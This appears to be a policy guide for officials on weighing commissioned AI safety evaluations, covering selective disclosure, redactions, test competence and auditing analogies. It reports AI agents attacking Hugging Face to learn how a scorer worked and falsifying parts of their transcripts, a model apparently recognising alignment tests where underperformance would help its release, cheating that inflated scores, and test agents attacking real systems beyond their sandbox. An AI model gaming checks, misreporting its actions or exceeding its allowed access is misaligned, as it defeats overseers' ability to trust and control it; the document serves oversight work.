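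The developer's summary can be clearer than the evaluator's report. METR's report on GPT-5 did not make clear which version METR had tested. Lucas Sato of METR later confirmed in a forum comment that it was gpt-5-thinking, agreed that the report would have been better if it had specified this, and pointed out that OpenAI's system card was clearer. A finding applies only to the version tested, so an official who read only METR's report would have missed important information. Reading both accounts of the same test is therefore worthwhile.

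Two accurate summaries of the same evaluation can leave very different impressions. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a related task, and a developer could truthfully have reported only those scores. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in samples without that incentive. This makes the high scores much less reassuring. OpenAI included the finding in its playbook, along with METR's finding that cheating had inflated an estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 6 hours to 13.

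Anthropic also gave a fair, short summary of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. Anthropic reported that METR and an internal team both endorsed its risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. An official who needs to know which arguments were weak still has to read the review.

The two reports on the Hugging Face incident allow a fuller comparison, although neither is a system card. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August 2026, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page report. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI's report also included no code and none of the agents' real messages to each other, only a hypothetical example. The METR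 and Redwood report quotes real messages and explains the agents' motives. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as legitimately obtained.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A government worried about agents stealing answers would ask the developer to protect them better. But if agents can falsify records of their own actions, the government also has to ask whether it can trust other evaluations that rely on such records.

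OpenAI's report revealed more than METR's about OpenAI's own failures, which were outside METR's agreed scope. According to Forlini, it showed that the company did not know about the breach until a week later and that its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test. Anyone who read only METR's report, assuming it covered all the failures, would have missed this.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that METR and Redwood carried out a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour, which informed OpenAI's own analysis. METR says it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming the report's claims was out of scope, but a hurried reader could assume that both organisations had checked it. When a developer mentions an outside evaluator, an official should find out which claims the evaluator checked.

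Haste can also make a developer's summary too reassuring. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three of its break-in incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later concluded in a fuller assessment that Claude had tended to disregard or misread considerable evidence that the targets were real, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Preparing for an outside investigation by METR also improved the public record. While gathering material for it, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, and these led it to the fourth incident.

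### How much selective disclosure matters

An example with invented numbers shows how much these powers can change the meaning of a report. Suppose 20% of new models have some dangerous property. A test detects it in 70% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. If evaluators test them all, 140 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones get an adverse report. The other 60 dangerous models and 760 safe ones get a favourable report. The table shows what an official should conclude under different publication practices.

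| What the official sees | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable report, with honest publication | 60 | 760 | 60 ÷ 820 = 7% |
| A favourable report, when half of adverse findings are edited out | 60 + 70 = 130 | 760 + 20 = 780 | 130 ÷ 910 = 14% |
| A favourable report, when the developer quotes the best of three | 131 | 800 | 131 ÷ 931 = 14% |
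| No report, when every model is tested and adverse reports are withheld | 140 | 40 | 140 ÷ 180 = 78% |
| No report, when half are tested, adverse reports are withheld and nobody knows which models were tested | 100 + 70 = 170 | 400 + 20 = 420 | 170 ÷ 590 = 29% |

If reports are honest, a favourable one lowers the estimated risk that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7%. If developers turn half of the adverse reports into favourable ones, another 70 dangerous models and 20 safe ones join the favourable group. The risk in that group is then 14%, twice what the official would assume from the test's accuracy. A favourable report is still evidence of safety, but it lowers the estimated risk by less than half as much as it would if reports were honest.

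A developer can get almost the same effect without editing any report, by commissioning three independent, honest evaluations and quoting the most favourable. Each evaluator catches a dangerous model 70% of the time, so all three catch it only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the other 66% of cases, about 131 of the 200 dangerous models, the developer has at least one favourable report to quote. The developer almost always has one for a safe model too.

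The official sees the same favourable quotation whatever the two missing reports contain, but the chance that the model is dangerous depends heavily on them. It is below 1% if all three reports were favourable, 26% if two were favourable and one adverse, and 94% if one was favourable and two were adverse.

These figures assume that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they all have the same limited access, the developer will have fewer disagreements to exploit, but three favourable reports will be much weaker evidence than the 1% figure implies.

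### Making silence informative

If everyone knows that every model gets tested, and developers withhold only adverse reports, a missing report means the results were adverse. The official should put the risk at 78%, the same as if the report had been published, so withholding it gains the developer very little.

The result is quite different when evaluators test only half of the models and nobody outside can tell which half. The models without a published report are then 500 that were never tested and 90 whose adverse reports were withheld. An official who sees no report should put the risk at 29%, not much above the original 20%, and cannot distinguish the developers of those 90 models from developers that never commissioned a test.

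A public register of evaluations would let officials distinguish models whose evaluations were not published from models that were never evaluated. Each entry would name the evaluator and the model version and would have to be made before the result was known, but it would not need to include any findings. An official would put the risk at 78% for a model that was in the register but had no published report, and at 20% for a model that wasn't in the register. The register would also show how many evaluators had tested a model, so someone reading a model's card that quotes one of three evaluators would know to ask about the other two.

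Existing lists of evaluations can't be used to identify the unpublished ones. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* covers only published evaluations, so it could not identify them even if it were complete. It also leaves out METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI discusses in its playbook.

Developers could reasonably object that competitors could learn from an entry that a new model was coming. METR treats the timing of evaluations as some of its most sensitive information. A government could keep each entry confidential until the model is released, but entries for models that developers only ever use internally would then never be published.

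An evaluation may also end without a report for innocent reasons, as when Apollo ran out of time while evaluating Claude Opus 4.6. The register would need to record when an evaluator stopped early or reached no conclusion. Otherwise officials would read too much into a missing report, and the 78% figure would be unfair to the developer.

More seriously, a register could discourage testing. A developer that expects a bad result may prefer to look untested, with an estimated risk of 20%, rather than be caught withholding a report, with an estimated risk of 78%. If enough developers did this, the untested group's risk would rise above 20%, and officials would have to adjust their estimates. A register therefore works best where a law or a purchasing contract already requires the test.

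The register also does not prevent or reveal edited conclusions. A report with softened conclusions is still published on time, and its entry in the register looks the same as an honest report's.

### What a redaction statement adds

An evaluator can partly address this by stating what the developer removed. METR's Hugging Face report opens by stating that, except where noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI had tried to agree on wording to describe each important redaction. Readers can learn from this statement whether METR thought any important redaction was left undescribed because the two failed to agree.

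METR's statement is useful because METR has seen both versions of the report and can tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or a damning result, which an official can't. An official who trusts the statement doesn't have to suspect, because of a cut passage, that the full report would have reached a different conclusion.

More detailed statements are possible. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text, including five passages left out of the public version. METR assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. These redactions were in Anthropic's report rather than METR's, but the same principle applies. A reader who knows the number of cuts and the reason for each has much more information than one given only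 a general assurance. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's first sabotage report and an unredacted draft of the internal review by Anthropic's staff.

Sato's forum comment listed the redactions for GPT-5. OpenAI's review led METR to remove details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list is three lines long and reveals no obvious secrets, so there seems little reason to leave such a list out of the report itself, where officials would be more likely to find it.

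A redaction statement covers only what the evaluator considers important to its own conclusions. METR called this a subjective judgement in the *Frontier Risk Report*, where some cuts are unmarked. How one company stores its passwords might make no difference to METR's general conclusion about runaway agents, yet matter a great deal to a ministry about to buy that company's product. The official should tell the evaluator what decision the government faces and ask whether anything removed is relevant to that decision.

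A statement about redactions can't cover material that was never in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to assess, because Anthropic's unpublished evidence had never been in the text. It also doesn't cover changes of emphasis, which METR disclosed separately in the Hugging Face report.

An evaluator's statement that nothing important was missing is much weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one. Under the Supplier contract, OpenAI must approve everything the evaluator publishes, which would include any complaint about OpenAI's redactions. An official should ask whether the evaluator had a written right, agreed before the work began, to say that something important was missing.

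## Whether the test was competent

An evaluator that has no ties to the developer, sees everything it asks for and publishes freely can still run a bad test. A careless test of a dangerous ability usually misses some of what the model can do, so the report tends to make the model look safer than it is, which helps the developer even though nobody intended it. Some mistakes make the model look more capable than it is, for instance when it finds the answers online. But an official who hopes to skip a government test should worry most about what the evaluator missed.

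### Three guides for evaluators

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators on 29 May 2026. In July, government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union completed *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide to tests marked by software. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote a companion note on reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the federal department ISED published.

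According to all three guides, a report should state what the test was for, how the evaluator ran it, which model and settings the evaluator used, and what could have distorted the result. Since a developer and several governments agree on this, an evaluator has no good excuse for omitting any of it except details that would help an attacker.

OpenAI was writing about tests of its own products. Its main advice is to try harder to draw out what a model can do, which would tend to raise scores for dangerous abilities, so self-interest doesn't explain it well. Other parts are more convenient for the company. OpenAI warns that a test of safeguards can exaggerate a problem if the evaluator devotes too many resources to the attack. That is true, but developers could also use it to answer an adverse finding. A footnote excludes tests of misalignment, which check whether a model pursues aims its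 developer did not intend. OpenAI's list of what to report also omits statistical uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

The network's guide leaves out more, including tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These omissions include most of the tests that matter for severe harm. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation without telling an official what a score of 60% means. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, the network's members plan to agree on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

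The Canadian institute does discuss interpretation, and it is the only one of the three to ask evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. It also suggests that evaluators share more with governments than with the public, and an official can quote that suggestion when asking for an unpublished appendix. But the institute says little about how hard an evaluator should try to draw out a model's abilities, and nothing about models that recognise that they are being tested. None of the three guides says what score should worry a government.

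### The wrong version

Developers keep changing a model until its release, and often afterwards. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about such changes, found no documented way for an outsider to verify that the model a provider now serves is the one in the evaluation report. The way a provider runs a model can also make it perform worse than it should, for example if the provider compresses it to save computing power.

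If a report gives only a product name, with no date or fixed version, an official can't tell whether the evaluator tested the released version. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, a report should state which tested version, if any, was identical to the released one, and which versions had their full safeguards. If the evaluator never tested the released version, the report should estimate how much its abilities differ from those of the tested version.

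Testing several versions can be an advantage. *Silent Updates* notes that for some dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported the highest score across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. That score doesn't describe the released model exactly, but it is useful to a cautious reader, because if even the highest score is below the threshold, the released model is probably below it too.

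### Too little effort

An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. The score also depends on how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. When the British institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million, performance on its simulated networks improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so even that result is only a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

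The number of attempts can change a test's conclusion. Suppose a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts. An evaluator that tries once will probably report a failure, but a criminal who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs $50, the expected cost of a success is $500, which would deter few serious attackers. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report the expected cost per success where they can.

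Commercial schedules leave little time to find out whether a different harness would double the score. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for evaluations that involve at least thousands of simulations.

An official should be wary of a low score reported without the budget, the number of attempts or a description of the tools. If the report gives results at several budgets, the official should check whether scores had levelled off by the highest one. The report should also include how often the model refused, because counting refusals as failures understates what the model can do.

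Evaluators can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result, because the prompts then suit those questions better than new ones. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests holding back 20–30% of the questions until the adjustments are finished. In a good report, the evaluator says whether they did this.

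### Tasks that are too narrow

A multiple-choice virology test measures whether a model can recognise correct answers. It doesn't show whether a novice with the model's help could grow a virus, which takes practical skill and many decisions that the questions don't cover. Even a very good test of this kind may not measure what the government wants to know.

Automation makes a mismatch between the tasks and the real-world harm more likely, because evaluators are tempted to choose tasks that software can mark. The sign of a mismatch is a conclusion much broader than the tasks, such as "the model poses little biological risk" after 100 questions about laboratory methods. An official should look for a passage that explains how the tasks relate to the harm and which parts of the harm the test left out. If the report has no such passage, the official should rely only on the model's results on the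 tasks themselves.

Even the narrow result has a margin of error. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, because a different set of similar questions could have produced a different score. If the danger threshold were 85%, the model would have scored below it, but its true ability could still be above it.

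### Faulty grading

Another AI model often grades the answers, since people can't read thousands of long ones. The grader can make the same mistake every time, such as counting a cautious but complete answer as a refusal. Both government guides therefore recommend that people check a sample of its grades. If a model graded the answers and the report doesn't give its rate of agreement with human graders, the official doesn't know how accurate the scores are.

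A missing file or a wrong answer key can make a capable model fail a task, and an answer left in the test environment can let a weak model pass. If every model failed a task, it may be very hard or impossible, so the report should say whether anyone confirmed that a solution exists. For agents, the report should also say how the evaluator looked for cheating and how the score changes when cheating counts as failure, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

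### A model that recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave twelve models records of tests and of ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each closed developer's models, the newest did best. Because the prompt specified what to look for, these figures measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. They don't show how often models consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks, or whether they then behave differently.

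The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In Apollo's experiment, OpenAI's o3 showed much more covert misbehaviour after researchers removed its thoughts of being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. The models and tasks differed, so the results may both be right. An official therefore can't assume either way whether test awareness spoiled a result.

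Some reports give the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. A high share is a reason to doubt the results, but the official can take only weak reassurance from a low one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal processing, regardless of what they wrote. The official should look for a comparison of behaviour in runs with and without signs of awareness, or for an experiment that changed the model's belief about being tested. If a report describes good behaviour but doesn't mention test awareness, the evaluator probably didn't check for it.

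### Re-grading a sample

An official can check the grading without repeating the test. The evaluator supplies the transcripts, the official picks some at random, and a specialist grades them again without seeing the original marks.

If 5% of the recorded grades are wrong, a randomly drawn transcript has a 95% chance of having the right grade. The chance that 59 transcripts all have the right grade is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%, so re-grading 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

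| Share of results with the wrong grade | Transcripts to re-grade for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers assume a large collection of transcripts, but they change only a little for a small one. If 10 transcripts in a collection of 200 had the wrong grade, the official would need 51.

If the specialist finds no errors in 59 transcripts, the error rate is probably below 5%. If the specialist finds one, the rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. In that case, the official should find out what caused the error and re-grade more transcripts, since a fault in the grading software may affect hundreds of results.

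An official worried about only one kind of grading error can check a smaller sample. Suppose a model scores 58% on a test with a danger threshold of 60%, but the grader has wrongly failed another 5% of its answers. The true score is 63%, above the threshold. The wrongly failed answers make up about 12% of all those marked as failures, so re-grading 24 failures gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This sample would not reveal wrong passes, but those make the model look more dangerous than it is.

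The official must choose the sample, because a developer or evaluator that chooses it can leave out embarrassing cases. The grader must also be competent. A virologist can mark 59 short answers in a day or two, but 59 agent transcripts with hundreds of steps each could take weeks. Re-grading also depends on accurate transcripts, and METR found that agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of some of their transcripts.

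### Re-running the model

Re-grading holds the model's answer fixed. If two competent graders disagree about the same transcript, either one of them is wrong or the marking rules are unclear. Re-running the model produces a new answer, which may differ by chance. A model that solves a task half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of runs, even if the grading is perfect. The network notes that answers still vary with how the provider processes requests when the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, is set to zero.

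An official who re-runs a test should compare success rates over many runs and not treat one changed answer as an error. Re-running costs more than re-grading and needs access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. But it can reveal faults that re-grading can't, such as a badly configured test harness or a model that the provider was serving in a degraded state.

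Neither check can reveal what the test did not measure. Grading answers to virology questions correctly, or running the same questions again, does not measure laboratory skill. In Irregular's cyber tests, a model attacked a real system outside the exercise in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. A grader who only had to decide whether the model had found the hidden information could have marked every run correctly without noting any attack. A random sample of 59 runs would have had less than a 0.6% chance of including one.

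### Lapses at two testers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that activity in cyber evaluations by Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute had gone beyond the intended boundaries. Both testers were running model versions with reduced safeguards, and in both cases the models reached the public internet. The institute had intentionally allowed this, but Irregular had meant its test to be isolated and had told the models that it was.

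AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff contained it within about an hour, and the investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

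The three-day delay is the more useful evidence about the institute's controls. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and it had not revisited a judgement about internet access made when models were weaker. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. That is a fault in the test as well as a safety problem, because failure in those runs would reveal little about the model's ability.

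At Irregular, a configuration error connected the test to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Irregular says the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic later admitted overstating a similar claim about its own incidents. Irregular plans to clarify how it agrees each test's set-up with its customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings".

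Even if both testers' published findings are correct, these lapses show that an evaluator can be wrong about what its test is connected to, which affects the results as well as other people's computers. A model with an unnoticed internet connection might look up an answer and get credit for solving the problem. Since a government evaluator and a commercial one both had lapses within days of each other, a government can't assume that running its own tests would be safer.

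In October, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which also covers evaluation. The agencies recommend telling agents exactly what is in scope, limiting network access to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop agents quickly. The practices are voluntary and were published after July's tests, so it would be unfair to judge those tests by them alone. But an official can now ask any evaluator whether it follows them, without waiting for an accreditation scheme. The AI Security Institute said on 1 October that it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations.

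Tighter controls can make test results harder to interpret. Irregular argues that some attack scenarios are less realistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. A model might therefore score lower in an autumn test than in a spring one only because it had fewer tools. OpenAI also promised to review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access and for reduced safeguards, which could give OpenAI more say over how its own models are tested. An official who compares results from before and after August 2026 should check what the model could access in each test.

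## Deciding how far to rely on a given report

A report seldom does equally well on every check. One evaluator may take no fee and get deep access, yet need the developer's approval to publish. Another may be free to publish but have had only three days with an early version of the model. It is better for an official to decide how far to rely on each finding separately. Averaging these facts into a score for the whole report doesn't work, because a gap that ruins one finding may not matter to another.

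### Four uses of a finding

| Use | What the government does | What the finding needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside | Decides as if the finding did not exist | Nothing |
| Lead | Aims its own test at the problem or gap that the finding points to | A claim specific enough to test |
| Corroboration | Counts the finding alongside its own test or other evidence | A known model version, a described method, disclosed terms, and sources of error that differ from those of the other evidence |
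| Substitute | Cancels its own test on that point | All of the above, plus access deep enough for the claim, an evaluator free to report gaps, and a clean spot check |

Apollo Research's entry in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 belongs in the first row, because Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. A favourable finding also belongs there if it concerns a version that nobody will use, or if material the developer refused to provide could reverse it. An official who sets a finding aside returns to the estimate they would have had without it, so doing this doesn't normally count against the model.

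A report used only as a lead doesn't need to be very reliable, because the government will test the claim itself. A government tester who reads SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals depended on separate filters knows exactly what to switch off. Even a badly compromised evaluator can supply a useful lead. The main danger is that a developer steers testers towards a minor problem and away from a serious one, so following up leads shouldn't take up the whole testing budget.

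Relying on a finding is riskier when it replaces a government test, because nothing else will catch the danger if the finding is wrong. When a wrong finding only corroborates a government test, it makes officials too confident, but the test may still catch the danger.

### How auditors use a company's expert

Financial auditors also decide how far to rely on an expert's work when a company's accounts depend on knowledge the auditors lack. For example, an actuary may calculate a company's pension debt, and few auditors are actuaries.

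Under the international standard ISA 620, an auditor who brings in an expert must assess the expert's competence and objectivity. If the expert is from outside the firm, the auditor must also ask about interests and relationships that could threaten that objectivity. The auditor then judges whether the work is adequate, including its assumptions, methods and source data, and remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. An official who cancels a test because of an outside evaluator's finding is likewise responsible for that decision, however eminent the evaluator.

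But a commissioned evaluator works under an agreement with the developer, and ISA 620 does not cover a company's own experts, who fall under another standard. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, also has different rules for specialists hired by auditors and those hired by the company. If a specialist hired by the auditors has a compromising relationship with the company, the auditors must do more checking themselves or hire someone else. If the company hired the specialist, the auditors must consider how far the company could influence the specialist's judgement, test the company data the specialist used, and evaluate the methods and important assumptions.

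Under the PCAOB's rules, how much an auditor checks a specialist's work depends on the risk of a serious error, the work's importance to the auditor's conclusion, the specialist's skill, and the company's ability to influence the specialist. These factors suit commissioned evaluations well. A report needs less checking if the evaluator is skilled and has little to fear from the developer, and more if its finding decides the whole question.

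The US Government Auditing Standards, which the Government Accountability Office writes for audits of public programmes, require auditors who want to use other auditors' work to get evidence of those auditors' qualifications and independence, and to decide whether the scope, quality and timing of the work suit the new audit. They may read the other team's working papers or retest part of its work. A competent AI evaluation can therefore fail this test solely because it was done six months ago to answer a different question.

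None of these standards bars auditors from using a specialist's work merely because the company paid for it. This is a strong argument for using commissioned evaluations, since auditors have dealt with the problem for much longer than AI officials have. The standards also require auditors to examine such work before accepting it.

Auditors can ask for a company's records, and if the company refuses, they can qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Officials often lack these powers. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite auditing standards as the precedent. A government can respond to a refusal in much the same way by moving the finding up a row in the table, from substitute to corroboration or from corroboration to lead.

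Actuaries also have settled methods that an auditor can check their work against. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that no such methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. This objection applies much less to a test of whether a model can break into a given network. For now, officials can reasonably accept some commissioned capability tests in place of their own, but they should rarely let a report's general judgement about loss of control replace their own.

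### The AI Assurance Levels

An official also needs to know how thorough the evaluation was. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, raw reasoning, some documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment |
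| 2, moderate | At least months; some access to internals, logs, staff interviews | In the areas sampled, the company's tests hold up and staff followed the rules | Systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | The company made no major undisclosed training run, and most concealment would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
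| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | The company kept its commitments even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, an evaluator might report that it tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader can conclude that the ability didn't show up under standard testing, but not that the company is safe, because the company may be running a riskier model internally or may have given the tested model new tools since. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for this kind of mistake, in which an audit's conclusions are correct for the part it examined but wrong for the whole.

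At level 2, the evaluator reproduces some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the evaluator. The evidence would begin to support a broad favourable claim about a company only at level 3. When the proposal appeared, its estimates of when the four levels could be reached ranged from "achievable now" to "possibly late 2027", and the later dates depended on heavy investment.

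The levels also include rules on independence. Level 2 calls for evaluators with several sources of income and disclosed terms, and level 3 requires funding from a source other than the audited company. An evaluator that a developer pays directly therefore can't reach level 3, however much access it has.

In October 2026, Anthropic went beyond the usual level 1 access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The access resembles level 2, although level 2 normally takes months.

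METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An assurance level describes what the evaluator saw, which in this case is much more than the reader sees. An official can't tell whether another competent evaluator would have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, so METR's conclusion can corroborate other evidence but is a poor substitute for an independent review of what was redacted.

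### How the stakes move the line

A government test is worth running if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000. Suppose a government's own test costs $500,000 and would catch 70% of the dangers that a commissioned evaluation missed.

In the invented example about publication, a model with a favourable report still had a 7% chance of being dangerous if evaluators published honestly. The test would find a missed danger 4.9% of the time (0.07 × 0.7), so it would pay for itself if the danger would cost more than about $10 million. If developers had softened half of the adverse reports, that chance rose to 14%, and the test would pay for itself if the danger would cost more than about $5 million.

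A ministry that wants a model without access to sensitive files to draft routine letters may well stand to lose less than either figure. It can use a decent commissioned report as a substitute for the test. For a government deciding whether to warn power companies, the possible loss is far above both figures, since even a short blackout could cost more. Doubts about the evaluator's independence matter most for decisions in between, where a change in the remaining risk can determine whether the test is worth its price.

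Money is one of the limits on government testing. CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for between 17 and 33 such assessments if the centre did nothing else. An agency in that position has to accept some commissioned findings without checking them, and should run its own tests where a wrong finding would do the most harm. It can also narrow those tests. If an outside evaluator has shown convincingly that a model has extensive knowledge of viruses, government testers can skip the knowledge questions and test whether the safeguards work.

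A government can rely on thinner evidence when a decision is easy to reverse. A ministry can switch off a drafting tool in an afternoon if a new finding contradicts the old one, but connecting a model to a hospital network calls for stronger evidence. Anyone relying on thinner evidence should write down what would make them stop, such as a new model version, new tools or a serious incident.

### Adverse and favourable findings

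Developers usually want reassuring reports, so pressure on an evaluator tends to push its findings in that direction. Governments can therefore generally rely more on an adverse finding than on a reassuring one, because the evaluator reported it despite any such pressure.

In the same invented example, an honest test raised an alarm for 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so an alarm was 14 times as likely for a dangerous model. If the evaluator softens half of its alarms, the figures fall to 35% and 2.5%. The ratio is still 14, so the official can trust each remaining alarm as much as before.

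The softening makes favourable reports weaker evidence of safety. With honest publication, a favourable report is about 3.2 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (95% against 30%). After the softening, it is only 1.5 times as likely (97.5% against 65%). In practice, adverse findings from a pressured evaluator may even be more reliable than usual, because the evaluator will probably drop the doubtful ones first.

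The argument reverses if the evaluator benefits from raising alarm, because its adverse findings then become less reliable. Suppose it changes one in ten of its favourable findings to adverse. Among 1,000 models, this adds 6 dangerous models and 76 safe ones to the adverse group. The chance that a model in that group is dangerous falls from 78% to 56%. This small bias has a large effect because most of the models are safe.

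An evaluator may be biased toward adverse findings if its donors are worried about AI, or if it sells a replacement for the safeguard it is testing. A developer may also welcome some findings that sound alarming, such as a high score for hacking, if they impress customers. Before giving an adverse finding extra weight, an official should therefore work out whether the developer and the evaluator would both have preferred the opposite result.

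When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected to a survey of how staff used the model, because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

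The criticism of the survey is easy to accept, because Anthropic could easily have refuted it if it were wrong. The agreement about risk needs more checking. Criticism elsewhere in a report makes a favourable conclusion somewhat more believable, since it shows the evaluator was willing to displease the developer. But an evaluator might criticise the reasoning and go easy on the conclusion, which matters more to the developer.

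### Why two evaluators may be one witness

Two favourable reports are stronger evidence of safety than one if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. In the running example, each evaluator misses 30% of dangerous models, so both miss the same 9%, or 18 out of 200. Both also clear about 722 of the 800 safe models. A model with two favourable reports then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, compared with 7% after one report.

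If the second evaluator makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the second report adds nothing and the chance stays at 7%. If a shared fault causes half of each evaluator's misses, the chance falls to about 5%.

Evaluators make the same errors when a developer gives them the same material. An early version of a model may lack an ability that later training adds, and every evaluator who tests that version will miss it. A setup guide that leaves out a useful tool will lower the model's scores in every evaluation that follows the guide. Two reviewers who read the same internal document can catch each other's reasoning errors, but neither can tell if the document is false.

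Much of the material an evaluator uses can come from the developer. METR (2026) says its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests over 10 business days. If another evaluator had received the same scores and agreed with METR, an error in those scores could have misled both.

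A shared supplier can cause the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one evaluation partner had built the tests behind all four of Claude's break-ins, and that each test wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. Treating the break-ins as four separate results about how Claude behaves in well-run tests would count one set-up mistake four times.

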